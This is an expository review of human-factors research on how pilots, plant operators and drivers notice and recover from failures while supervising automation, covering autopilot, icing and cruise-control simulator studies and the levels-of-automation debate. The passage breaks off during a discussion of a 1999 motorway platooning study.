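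The two results fit the idea that the best role depends on where the evidence of a failure appears. Monitors did as well as controllers when a gauge showed the problem, and perhaps slightly worse when only the controls and the aircraft's movement did. But Van Den Eijkel and colleagues tested each problem separately and did not test whether role mattered more for icing than for engine failure. With 20 pilots and such a small effect, the apparent difference could easily be due to chance. The problems also differed in other ways, since the engine failure developed faster and affected roll instead of pitch.

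### Correcting a problem without noticing it

Two pilots flying by hand noticed the icing only when the aircraft began to stall. They seem to have kept pushing the column forward or trimming the nose down without realising that they were compensating for a problem. McDonnell had observed the same kind of adaptation in 1966. The ice kept building up until the two pilots could no longer compensate for it.

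Something similar may have happened with the engine failure. Without correction, the aircraft would have reached a steep bank after 22 seconds, but one pilot flying by hand took 42 seconds to mention a problem. That pilot must have been correcting the bank for some time before reporting it. In such cases, pilots start correcting before they detect the failure, at least as the experiment measured detection.

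Other pilots used their control of the aircraft to test it. They stopped trimming and took all pressure off the column to see what the aircraft would do. Kessel and Wickens had listed small tests like this among the advantages of manual control. A pilot who suspects a problem while monitoring must disconnect the autopilot to do the same.

Only six of the pilots who noticed the effects of the icing named icing as a plausible cause. Others suspected that the trim system was moving by itself, that the elevator had jammed, or that cargo or passengers had shifted. All the pilots diagnosed the engine failure correctly. The experiment did not compare how well pilots recovered in the two roles.

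The results may not carry over directly to airline flying. The pilots did not normally fly this type of aircraft, which probably made unusual behaviour harder to recognise, but being in an experiment probably made them more alert. An airliner would also have warned them of an engine failure or an approaching stall. Each pilot encountered each problem twice, though only two said they recognised the engine failure from the earlier flight, and only one said this about the icing.

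### Back-driven controls

The Delft simulator had back-driven controls, so the column and wheel moved whenever the autopilot made an input. Most aircraft have them, but some newer models with electronic flight controls do not. In those aircraft, the autopilot can make a large correction while the pilot's controls stay still.

When the pilots were monitoring, 12 of the 20 noticed the icing from the movement of the column, and the other 8 noticed it only when the aircraft began to stall. Those 8 included 2 of the 13 pilots who had their hands on the column and 6 of the 7 who did not. On average, the pilots with their hands on the column noticed the icing 23 seconds earlier (p = .008).

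If all 20 monitors averaged 77.7 seconds, and those with their hands on the column were 23 seconds faster than those with their hands off, the 13 pilots in the first group must have averaged about 70 seconds and the other 7 about 93. Controllers, who flew by hand, also averaged about 70 seconds, so the whole advantage of controlling over monitoring in this problem came from the longer times of the monitors who had their hands off the column.

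The Illinois experiments left open whether controllers benefit from feeling the controls move or from knowing which inputs they have chosen. Monitors with their hands on a moving column can feel the inputs but do not choose them. Their results suggest that feeling the movement may be enough for a slow problem like icing. It may not be enough for a sudden change in control order, because knowing their own input helps people notice within about a second that the response is wrong.

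The pilots chose where to put their hands, so the comparison does not prove that holding the column caused the earlier detection. Those who held it may have been more careful monitors. Some said their employer recommends keeping hands near the controls below 10,000 feet, and the icing began at about 7,500 or 8,000 feet. A stronger test would randomly assign pilots to hold the column or keep their hands off it. It would also need a group whose column did not move, since every pilot at Delft had back-driven controls.

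Back-driven controls did not help pilots notice the engine failure. Thirteen monitors again had their hands on the column, but none named its movement as the first cue. By the time the average pilot noticed the failure, the pressure gauge had been falling for 20 seconds, but the wheel had turned only about 10 degrees, assuming it turned at a steady rate. Pilots used the gauge because it gave clearer evidence sooner.

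Designers of aircraft without back-driven controls could therefore try showing the autopilot's inputs on a display. Some pilots at Delft said the lack of a trim indicator made the icing harder to detect and diagnose. But an indicator would help only if pilots looked at it, whereas a pilot holding a moving column can feel a change while looking elsewhere.

Another remedy is to stop using the autopilot when it might hide a problem. *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* (van den Eijkel, 2023) quotes official US guidance that pilots of small aircraft should consider flying without the autopilot when they can see ice, because it may mask changes in how the controls feel. Van den Eijkel points out that the guidance does not specify those changes or how to watch for them with the autopilot on. The two late detections during manual flight show that switching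 the autopilot off is not a complete solution.

Holding the column could also make takeover safer, though the Delft experiment did not test this. An autopilot compensating for a failed engine may be holding the wheel far to one side. If the pilot disconnects it without maintaining that input, the aircraft can roll suddenly, as it has in some accidents. A pilot with both hands on the wheel might feel how much correction the autopilot is applying.

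### Recovering from an autopilot malfunction

Gawron summarises two simulator studies from the 1990s on how pilots deal with an autopilot that starts to fly the aircraft incorrectly. In 1996, D. B. Beringer studied 29 pilots with at least 300 hours of flying experience. The autopilot rolled the aircraft at either 1 or 6 degrees per second, pitched it at 0.2 degrees per second, or ran the trim steadily towards nose-up.

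Response times ranged from 21.2 to 85.1 seconds for the slow pitch change and from 11.8 to 53.8 seconds for the fast roll. The fast-roll times are too long to show how quickly pilots noticed the problem. An aircraft rolling at 6 degrees per second would bank about 70 degrees in 11.8 seconds and complete almost a full roll in 53.8. Pilots had probably noticed earlier and were holding the aircraft level against the autopilot until they disconnected it, which was when timing stopped.

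Beringer observed that some pilots disconnected the autopilot immediately, while others overrode it by moving the controls against its inputs. Disconnecting it ends the unwanted inputs, but the pilot then has to fly the aircraft in whatever state the autopilot has left it. Overriding gives the pilot time to work out what is happening, but the autopilot may keep pushing the other way. A pilot who is overriding has detected the problem and begun correcting it but has not completed the takeover, so a single response time cannot describe all of these steps.

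Beringer and Harris followed this up in 1997 with 24 pilots who had 290 to 10,000 hours of experience. The researchers chose malfunctions that ranged from very subtle to very obvious. The times below show when the pilot first responded to or recognized the problem.

| Malfunction | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid roll, 12 to 15 degrees per second | 1.1 s | 4.9 s |
| Rapid pitch down | 3.6 s | 15.8 s |
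| Slow pitch change, 0.2 degrees per second | 0.3 s | 73.7 s |
| Slow drift of the attitude indicator | 12.7 s | 263 s |

The attitude indicator shows whether the aircraft is pitching or banking. When the indicator drifted slowly, one pilot took more than four minutes to respond. Every pilot responded to the rapid roll within five seconds, but the aircraft could have banked by 60 degrees or more in that time. The fastest response to the slow pitch change came after 0.3 seconds, when the nose would have moved by less than a tenth of a degree, so it was almost certainly a coincidence.

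These ranges show how much detection depends on the malfunction, and how much pilots differ when the signs are subtle. The studies did not include pilots flying by hand, so they cannot show whether monitoring makes recovery worse. To make that comparison, researchers would have to give both groups a fault in the aircraft itself, such as a jammed elevator, because pilots flying by hand have no autopilot to disconnect. They would also need to measure separately how long pilots take to notice the fault, take control and return to a safe flight path.

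## Experiments on rare failures and on recovering from them

The Illinois experiments used frequent, expected failures and tested detection but not recovery. Later experiments came closer to real supervision, though they seldom combined rare failures with recovery. Some made failures less frequent and gave people other work to do, while others removed the automation and measured how well people managed without it.

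### Monitoring automation that usually works

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether people stop checking automation that usually works. Forty people took part in two experiments on a simple flight simulation. In the first, they tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored the system for malfunctions. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, give more details of what appears to be the same experiment, which had 24 participants.

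The computer monitored four gauges, and 16 times every ten minutes one of the pointers moved away from its normal position. Usually the computer detected the malfunction, turned on a red light and corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the key for that gauge. The computer always caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions for some participants and 9 for others. For a third group, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. With the more reliable computer, participants had one failure to find about every five minutes, a tenth of the rate at Illinois.

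Everyone detected failures at about the same rate at first. From the second ten minutes onwards, people with the alternating computer detected significantly more of its failures than people with the constant one. After 40 minutes they were detecting over 80%, while the others' rate stayed low. Gawron gives figures for a similar experiment from a 1996 review by Parasuraman and others. People who looked after the gauges without automation detected 70% of the malfunctions, while those who supervised the automation detected less than 40% (less than 60% for pilots).

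Parasuraman and his co-workers called this complacency. They suggested that people form a fixed opinion of a device when they first use it and keep it as long as the device behaves consistently. Detection was no different whether the constant computer caught 14 malfunctions or 9, although people who adjusted their checking to the computer's record would have watched the worse one more closely. The groups were small, however, and Gawron mentions another experiment from the same review in which detection got worse as the automation became more reliable.

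The instructions may have contributed to the low detection rates, because they told participants to focus on tracking and fuel while still supervising the gauges. But everyone received the same instructions, and people with the constant computer missed more failures than people with the alternating one without doing any better at tracking or fuel management. In the second experiment, where the gauges were the only task, people detected failures very efficiently however reliable the computer was, so poor detection depended on having other work to do.

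Automation with a complacent supervisor can still catch more malfunctions than a person working alone. Suppose the supervisor catches 35% of the malfunctions that the computer misses. With the better computer, the two together catch 0.875 + 0.125 × 0.35, or about 92%, compared with 70% for a person without automation. With the worse computer they catch about 72%, barely more than the person alone. Complacency does the most harm when the automation misses the most dangerous malfunctions.

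Two failures in ten minutes is still a high rate. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman gave people only one failure to find in a whole session. People who had several tasks were more likely to miss it than people who only monitored, and more likely to miss it late in the session than early.

The computer also failed completely in the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment, so participants had to find all 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute period themselves. People who had worked with a computer of constant reliability improved but did not catch up with the others. The earlier automation therefore had a lasting effect on detection. The experiment did not test whether people could run a system that had gone wrong, because correcting a malfunction took only one key press.

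### Lost skill and lost knowledge

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why running such a system might be difficult. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the system and take over in abnormal conditions. The operator then gets little practice and has to work by hand only when the work is hardest. She wrote mainly about process plants, and she based her argument on other people's studies without testing it in an experiment.

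She began with manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments. A beginner corrects too much or too late, so the output swings above and below the target. The sense of how much to adjust, and when, fades without use, so after a long period of monitoring a former expert may control the process like a beginner. Faults also become harder to diagnose, because the operator cannot tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction.

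Operators also need two kinds of knowledge. The first is a general understanding of how the plant behaves. People build this up by acting on the plant and seeing the results, and they recall it less easily if they rarely use it. Bainbridge warned that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on what they had learned as manual operators, and that their successors would not have this experience. The second is knowledge of what the plant is doing now, what is likely to happen next and what the operator has already decided to do about it. Some manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture, but someone who has to take over within seconds has no time to do so.

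An operator can lack manual skill, a general understanding of the plant, or knowledge of its current state without lacking the other two. An operator with excellent manual skill may not know what the plant has been doing for the past ten minutes, and one who has followed every reading may still make the output swing. Practice improves skill and general understanding, but operators can learn the plant's current state only through time or close involvement.

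Bainbridge therefore suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. She thought the plant should shut down automatically where this is simple and cheap. The response should also be automatic if a failure develops within seconds, because a person has no time to work out what is happening. For slower failures, operators could learn a few responses so thoroughly that they can stabilise the plant first and think afterwards. Simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults, so she recommended teaching general strategies as well as specific responses. She concluded that the most successful automation may require the most training, because its operators have the fewest chances to practise.

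### Deciding without the expert system

Endsley and Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995. Their participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision. The level of automation ranged from people deciding for themselves to the expert system deciding and acting alone. At the levels in between, the system offered advice, asked for consent before acting, or acted unless the person vetoed its choice.

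When the expert system failed, people had to make the decisions themselves. Those who had worked with more automation took longer to decide and had lower situation awareness. They had perceived the basic information about as well as people working by hand but had understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because people process information less actively when they follow a decision than when they make one. If the participants had stopped looking at the screen, their perception should have suffered too.

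The link between awareness and slow decisions is a correlation, so low awareness may not have caused the delay. People who had been making the decisions themselves also had more recent practice, which could explain why they were faster. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving everyone the same amount of recent practice, then briefing half of them on the current situation just before the failure. If the briefing removed the delay, low awareness would be the cause.

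Decision time measures only one part of recovery, the step between finding that the automation has failed and acting. The task did not require participants to control a moving vehicle, so we cannot infer from a slow decision how well someone would steer after taking over.

### Sharing the task with the computer

If passive work is the problem, leaving people part of the task might help. Kaber and Endsley tested this with a scale of ten levels of automation. They divided a task into monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and assigned each function to the person, the computer or both. The table shows six of the ten levels.

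| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual Control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Action Support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| Batch Processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| Decision Support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| Supervisory Control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Full Automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

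Thirty students watched coloured boxes move towards the centre of a screen and tried to eliminate them before they got there. More boxes appeared than anyone could eliminate, so the students needed a strategy for choosing between them. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the computer stopped helping three times, for a minute each, and the student worked by hand. In the other two, the screen froze three times while the student answered questions about the current situation and what would happen next.

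People dealt with more boxes when the computer helped to carry out their decisions. They did considerably better with Action Support and Batch Processing than with Manual Control, and also better than at levels where the person and the computer generated options together, such as Decision Support. Kaber and Endsley attributed this difference to overload. Bainbridge describes a similar result from a 1980 study by Ephrath, in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and then also had to check the computer's. Intermediate automation can therefore mean more work or less, depending on which functions the person and the computer share.

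These results concern normal operation. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber found that automating the implementation of decisions helped while the automation worked, but people who had not been implementing decisions themselves recovered less well when it failed. Although Batch Processing did well in normal operation, it is a risky choice by that standard because the computer does all the implementing. With Action Support, the person still does some of it.

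Recovery in this experiment meant performance during the minutes of manual control. Participants did not have to detect a hidden fault or work out its cause, since the computer handed the task back to them. A one-minute score also combines the first few seconds with the rest. Someone who did nothing for ten seconds and then worked normally would lose about a sixth of the usual score, as could someone who was slightly slower throughout, but the ten-second delay would be far more dangerous in an aircraft near the ground.

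Gawron summarises a 2000 experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier that came closer to testing diagnosis. Thirty maritime students dealt with disturbances in a ship's systems. One kind of support required them to enter readings from the affected systems before it gave advice, and the other made the diagnosis on its own. Both gave the same advice, but students with the fully automatic version took more incorrect actions. After the experimenters removed the support, the students who had entered readings approached problems in a more structured way. Entering readings is a small part of the work, so this result is encouraging for designers who cannot leave people much to do.

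Partial automation may also help with detection. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when a computer found the target and they controlled the weapon's release than when the whole process was automatic.

Designers can also share a task over time, by having the automation do it for a while and then return it to the person. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that this improved people's monitoring of the automation, whether the handover followed a plan or depended on how well the person was performing. The result is similar to that of the transfer experiment at Illinois, where people who had first controlled the system became better monitors.

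Frequent handovers could themselves cause trouble if people performed badly each time they took the task back. Parasuraman and colleagues reported a test of this in 1992. Eighteen people alternated between doing a task by hand and leaving it to the computer, in ten-minute periods, and another six worked without automation for comparison. Performance did not drop significantly after the return to manual control. However, the scores were ten-minute averages, which can hide a brief problem. If tracking error doubled for the first 15 seconds and was normal afterwards, the score would rise by less than 4%. The handovers were also planned, so participants were ready for them.

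What people do while the automation is on may matter more than how much of the time they work by hand. In *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, 30 people spent between none and all of their time under automation. The share of time under automation had little effect on their performance or situation awareness compared with the level of automation, but it did affect how hard they felt they were working.

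### Does more automation mean worse recovery?

Christopher Wickens, whose early work with Kessel was about detection, later took part in a dispute over the lumberjack effect. This is the hypothesis that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails, as taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises the main evidence, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that three of them published with Huiyang Li in 2014.

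The meta-analysis ranked the versions of automation within each experiment by degree. Automation has a higher degree if the computer does more of a given stage of the work or also takes on later stages. In a hospital, for example, a computer could call attention to abnormal symptoms, diagnose the illness, recommend a treatment and deliver the drug. The analysts then calculated how closely this ranking matched the ranking of people's results on each measure. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 that it fell with every increase.

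| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit of more automation in normal operation is well supported, but the decline in performance after a failure is less certain. Five of the nine experiments showed a decline, and the other four showed either no clear relation or a small benefit. The average correlation was significant at p = .03 in a one-sided test, which counts only a decline as evidence. A two-sided test would give about .06. The correlations use only the order of the conditions, so they do not show how many seconds or errors an extra degree of automation adds.

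The correlation after failure varied widely between experiments. It was −0.84 in Endsley and Kiris's navigation task and close to zero in Endsley and Kaber's task with the boxes. That does not contradict their finding about implementation, because recovery can depend on which function a person gives up even if it does not decline steadily from one level of automation to the next.

The best-known conclusion from the meta-analysis is that performance after a failure gets much worse when automation goes from analysing information to choosing actions. Six experiments crossed this boundary, but only two of them, both from Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin, measured performance after a failure. The average correlation in those two was −0.90. Keeping people involved in choosing what to do is reasonable advice, and it agrees with Endsley and Kiris's account of passive processing, but this average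 is weak evidence for it.

The meta-analysis also does not separate the parts of recovery. Its measure covers any task that people had to resume after the automation broke down, including finding faults, making decisions and keeping readings within limits. An average across these tasks can suggest that recovery gets worse, but it does not show whether people were slow to notice the failure, poor at diagnosing it or poor at operating the controls.

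In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) questioned whether the effect applies outside the laboratory. Most of the 18 experiments had tested students on simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued in 2018 that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers cannot predict performance in a power station from performance on a simple on-screen task. In the 2020 study, they tested professional operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The operators ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system with the help of a computerised system that had a manual version and three degrees of automation.

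More automation did not make the operators significantly worse at dealing with a failure, and it improved their situation awareness by Jamieson and Skraaning's measure. The researchers concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues objected mainly to the kind of failure studied. A valve in the plant failed to close, while the system that supported the operators kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, such as a support system that recommends the wrong step or suddenly stops. A working support system might well make it easier to handle a broken valve. The objection is a good one, but the finding is still relevant. Supervisors have to deal with both kinds of failure, and in the Illinois experiments, too, the controlled system changed while the autopilot kept working.

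They also questioned the measure of situation awareness. It was based on operators' answers about which readings were important, and someone can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues added that the operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation in their own ratings. Ratings are weaker evidence than performance, but the operators may have noticed difficulties that the performance measures missed.

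The study also had only eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, which may be too few to reveal a moderate loss of performance. It didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test the other half of the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues acknowledged that their meta-analysis included few professionals in realistic settings, and they left open whether the effect applies there. To settle the question, an experiment would have to make the support system itself fail without warning, and include enough professional crews to detect a moderate effect.

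### What airline pilots remember

Bainbridge's argument about fading skill concerns years of working with automation, which no laboratory session can reproduce. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots who had that experience. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it.

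In a simulator, the pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away. They flew by hand, both with a flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, and with only the basic instruments. All 16 had practised flying on basic instruments thoroughly in their original training, but only two still did so at least sometimes.

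The pilots' control of the aircraft was mostly intact. During the arrival and the approach, neither the type of automation nor recent practice significantly affected how often they strayed from the assigned course, speed or altitude. The missed approach was harder. The table shows 12 errors in 32 speed assignments on basic instruments and 2 in 32 with the flight director, although the text reverses the comparison.

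Navigation without the computer went much worse. The pilots could still tune the older radio equipment and fly to a station, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they had to break off the approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the whole sequence without a mistake.

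Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that normally warns the crew about them. A second pilot in the cockpit carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice. The table shows the percentage of pilots who took each step.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
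| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left the assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left the assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

Almost every pilot noticed each fault, but many failed to prevent its consequences. An experiment that stopped when the pilot mentioned the fault would have recorded nearly perfect performance. But Casner and colleagues did not report how quickly the pilots mentioned the faults, so some may have noticed a fault only after the aircraft had begun to stray.

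Finding the cause did not guarantee a good outcome either. When the airspeed readings were wrong, all but one pilot eventually diagnosed the problem. Yet all but one flew slowly enough to set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, but only 5 added thrust. Half the pilots had at most 2 warnings before they resolved the problem, and the rest had between 4 and 13. With the faulty altimeter, all 5 pilots who did not check another instrument left their altitude, as did 7 of the 11 who checked.

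These results fit Bainbridge's concern about knowledge better than her concern about manual skill. They also agree with a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. People who had learned to control the aircraft well retained that skill well, but the participants' memory for procedures and ability to keep track of the flight had declined considerably. But Bainbridge's warning was about a generation that never works by hand, and the 747 pilots had all learned to fly manually, so their results do not show how well pilots with less manual training would keep control.

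The study also does not prove that automation caused the pilots' difficulties. Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, or compare them with pilots who still navigated with the older equipment. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their reasoning skills if they let their minds wander instead of following what the automation is doing. But there were only 16 pilots, and some may simply have been less attentive people or had a bad day in the simulator.

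Casner and colleagues recommended more practice in navigation and diagnosis, perhaps on inexpensive computer simulators. They were less confident about asking pilots to monitor more actively, because people find it hard to concentrate on a system that seldom fails. But pilots who had at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in airline training handled the three faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues thought this training might be limited to a few familiar failures, which would leave pilots without the general strategies that Bainbridge had recommended for unforeseen faults.

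## Driving simulator experiments on noticing failures

A driver who switches on automatic steering has much the same role as the monitors in the Illinois experiments, with far less preparation than an airline pilot. Writers on automated driving often cite the Illinois results as a reason to expect drivers to respond slowly. How well those results apply to driving depends on whether driving resembles tracking and whether failures in an automated car resemble a change in control dynamics.

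### Steering compared with tracking and flying

Steering is close to pursuit tracking with a preview of the road ahead, and the preview may help monitors most. Monitors in the Illinois experiments could not tell what the autopilot should be doing at each moment, but a driver who sees a bend coming knows the steering wheel should start to turn. If it stays still, the driver has evidence of a failure before the car leaves its path, though the preview gives no such evidence on a straight road.

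Several faults change a car's dynamics. If the front tyres lose their grip on ice, the car turns less for the same movement of the steering wheel, which is a drop in gain. A heavy load makes the car slower to gain or lose speed. A burst tyre pulls the car to one side and alters its response to steering. Lost power steering leaves the relation between wheel and path unchanged but makes the wheel much harder to turn, so a driver would feel it at the next turn only if they were steering by hand.

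In most experiments on automated driving, the car itself stays the same, but the automation stops steering, steers wrongly or fails to brake. The autopilot also failed in the 1968 landing study by Vreuls and colleagues. People driving by hand have no automation to fail, so researchers who want to compare them with people supervising automation have to give the drivers a substitute event, such as a gust of wind or a car braking ahead.

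Drivers also have less training and support than pilots. Airline pilots practise failures in simulators throughout their careers and usually have a colleague watching the same instruments. Most drivers pass one test, never train for a failure of automatic steering and have nobody to catch what they miss.

They often have less time as well. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, with 0.85 metres to spare on each side. At 108 km/h on a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, it reaches the edge of the lane about 1.4 seconds after its wheels straighten. On a straight road, a car pointing half a degree off course reaches the edge in about 3 seconds. In the Delft icing problem, the autopilot could compensate for 92 seconds.

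Driving experiments usually time the first movement of the brake or steering wheel instead of asking drivers to report when they notice a failure. That time also includes deciding to act and moving a hand or foot into place, so it is longer than the detection time alone.

### A drifting car and a gust of wind

Desmond, Hancock and Monette (1998) ran the closest early counterpart to the Illinois work, a simulator experiment reported in *Fatigue and automation-induced impairments in simulated driving performance*. Each driver drove once by hand and once under automatic control. The automation failed early, midway and late in the automated drive, and each time the car drifted towards the edge of the road. The driver then had to steer until the system worked again. At the same three stages of the manual drive, a gust of wind pushed the car in the same direction and equally far.

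This matching is the best feature of the design, since drivers in both roles faced the same movement of the car. Drivers controlled their lane position better after the gusts than after the automation failures. Desmond and colleagues concluded that transport systems should keep the driver involved in driving. They thought automation makes driving seem less demanding, so tired drivers put in too little effort. But drivers reported more fatigue after both drives, so fatigue alone does not explain the difference in lane control.

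The experiment assessed recovery. Late detection could have contributed to the result, because a driver who notices a drift late starts correcting from further off course. But drivers in the automated condition also had to take hold of the wheel and get used to steering again, while those in the manual condition had been steering all along. A score for lane position combines these effects. To separate them, the researchers would have needed to record when each driver noticed the drift, for example by having drivers press a button.

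Measuring detection would still not have tested Wickens and Kessel's claim directly, because neither the gust nor the drift changed how the car responded to the steering wheel. Both are closer to the flight-path deviations that Ephrath and Curry studied, which pilots noticed sooner when monitoring.

Later papers blur these distinctions. Van Den Eijkel and colleagues cite the drift experiment as having a similar result to the tracking studies in which controllers noticed a change sooner. Pradhan, Crossman and Sypniewski, in *Improving Driver Engagement During L2 Automation*, cite Wickens and Kessel's 1979 article on the disadvantages of taking back manual control, although no participant in that experiment did so.

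### Cruise control that does not brake

Other early experiments used adaptive cruise control, which regulates the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead while the driver steers. The driver therefore controls one part of the task and monitors the other, as Ephrath and Curry's pilots did when they flew one axis by hand.

*Safety effects of adaptive cruise controls in critical traffic situations* (Nilsson, 1996) compared people driving with and without adaptive cruise control in a Swedish simulator. The cruise control could not detect stationary vehicles and gave no warning when the car approached a queue of them. According to the review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014), 4 of the 10 drivers with cruise control hit the queue, compared with 1 of the 10 without it. If cruise control made no difference,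 chance alone would put at least four of the five crashes in the cruise control group about 15% of the time.

Young and Stanton (1997), in *Automotive automation*, reported the same result as a percentage, with 80% of the collisions occurring with cruise control on. The percentage sounds more decisive than the count, which was four out of five collisions.

The drivers with cruise control were not slower in general. When a vehicle suddenly pulled out, they braked after 1.11 seconds, compared with 1.17 for the others. When the car ahead braked hard and a sound warned them that the cruise control had reached its limit, they took 1.33 seconds, compared with 1.49. Nilsson found no sign that higher workload or lower alertness had caused the extra collisions, and suggested that drivers expected too much of the system. A driver who has often felt the car slow down behind moving traffic may wait for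 it to do the same behind a stationary queue.

In a simulator experiment at Southampton, published in 1997, Stanton, Young and McCaulder had drivers follow another car with cruise control on, then made the system fail without warning at a set point. Four of the 12 drivers hit the car ahead. With so few people, the true share of drivers who would crash could be from about 10% to 65%.

Young and Stanton write that the faulty system failed to detect the other car braking, whereas de Winter and colleagues write that it accelerated when it should not have. The difference matters because people usually notice an unwanted action more easily than a missing one, as the airline pilots in the 1968 study did. Neither account compares the collisions with those of people driving by hand in the same situation, so the experiment shows that many drivers failed to cope, but it does not show that the cruise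 control made them worse.

Later experiments did include manual drivers. The table gives average times from the review by de Winter and colleagues. The automation controlled only speed in the first two rows and also steered in the last two.

| Event | With automation | Driving by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead slows suddenly, cruise control fails to brake | 1.59 s | 0.81 s |
| Another car cuts in | 3.21 s | 1.34 s |
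| Car ahead brakes hard, speed control fails | 1.60 s | 0.85 s |
| Animal runs onto the road, sensors miss it | 1.51 s | 0.94 s |

Each row is based on only 13 to 41 people, but the differences are large and all in the same direction. A manual driver has reason to brake as soon as the car ahead slows, while a driver using cruise control has reason to brake only once it is clear that the system will not. The longer response times therefore do not show that people monitoring automation take longer to notice that it has failed. If a working system would have started braking after 0.7 seconds, the average response of 1.59 seconds in the first row came only 0.89 seconds after the first sign of a failure. The longer total response time still makes a crash more likely.

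The last two rows come from a 2013 experiment by Damböck and colleagues, who started timing when the driver first looked at the hazard. The extra 0.6 to 0.75 seconds therefore came after that first look. Drivers may have needed the time to understand the situation, see whether the car would react, or move a foot to the brake.

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) describes a computer model of drivers whose cruise control fails silently. The model treats this waiting much as Gai and Curry's model treated a monitor's expectations. As a driver approaches another car, the other car's image grows, and a manual driver brakes when enough of this evidence has accumulated. The model can explain the longer response times with automation in two ways. The driver may accumulate the evidence more slowly, or may ignore the growth that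 would be normal if the cruise control were about to brake and accumulate only the excess. Both versions reproduce the delays, so the response times alone do not show whether drivers are inattentive or relying on a reasonable prediction.

Some comparisons found no delay with automation. Kondo and colleagues found no significant difference between cruise control and manual driving in four situations that required hard braking. Lank and colleagues found none among truck drivers when the vehicle ahead slowed without showing brake lights, even though the automation steered and controlled speed. In another simulator, people took over when the automation was likely to reach its limits and left it on when it was likely to stay within them. Overall, though, de Winter and colleagues found far more evidence that drivers using automation responded more slowly and had more collisions or near-collisions.

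*Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015) points out that many participants in cruise control experiments had never used the system before. Experience could help, because owners become more aware of the system's limits the longer they have it. But it could also make them more willing to wait for the car to brake, after months in which it always has.

Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, reports on a study of hazards in general at Macquarie University in Australia. People supervising automation recognised hazards more slowly than people driving, and overestimated both their awareness of the situation and their readiness to respond. The time taken to recognise a hazard is closer to a measure of detection than braking time is, but someone can see a hazard promptly without noticing that the automation has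 missed it.

### When half the drivers did nothing

In 1999, Dick de Waard and colleagues tested a system that controlled both steering and speed on a special motorway where cars travelled in close groups. Twenty people drove in a simulator, both normally and under automation. In an emergency, the participant's car was leading a group when another car cut in only 0.1 metres ahead. The automation did not respond properly, so the driver had to brake.

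Ten of the 20 drivers never pressed the brake. De Waard's slides in *Automatisch rijden* divide the drivers into three groups that responded, of one (5%), six (30%) and three (15%) people, and a group of ten (50%) that did not.

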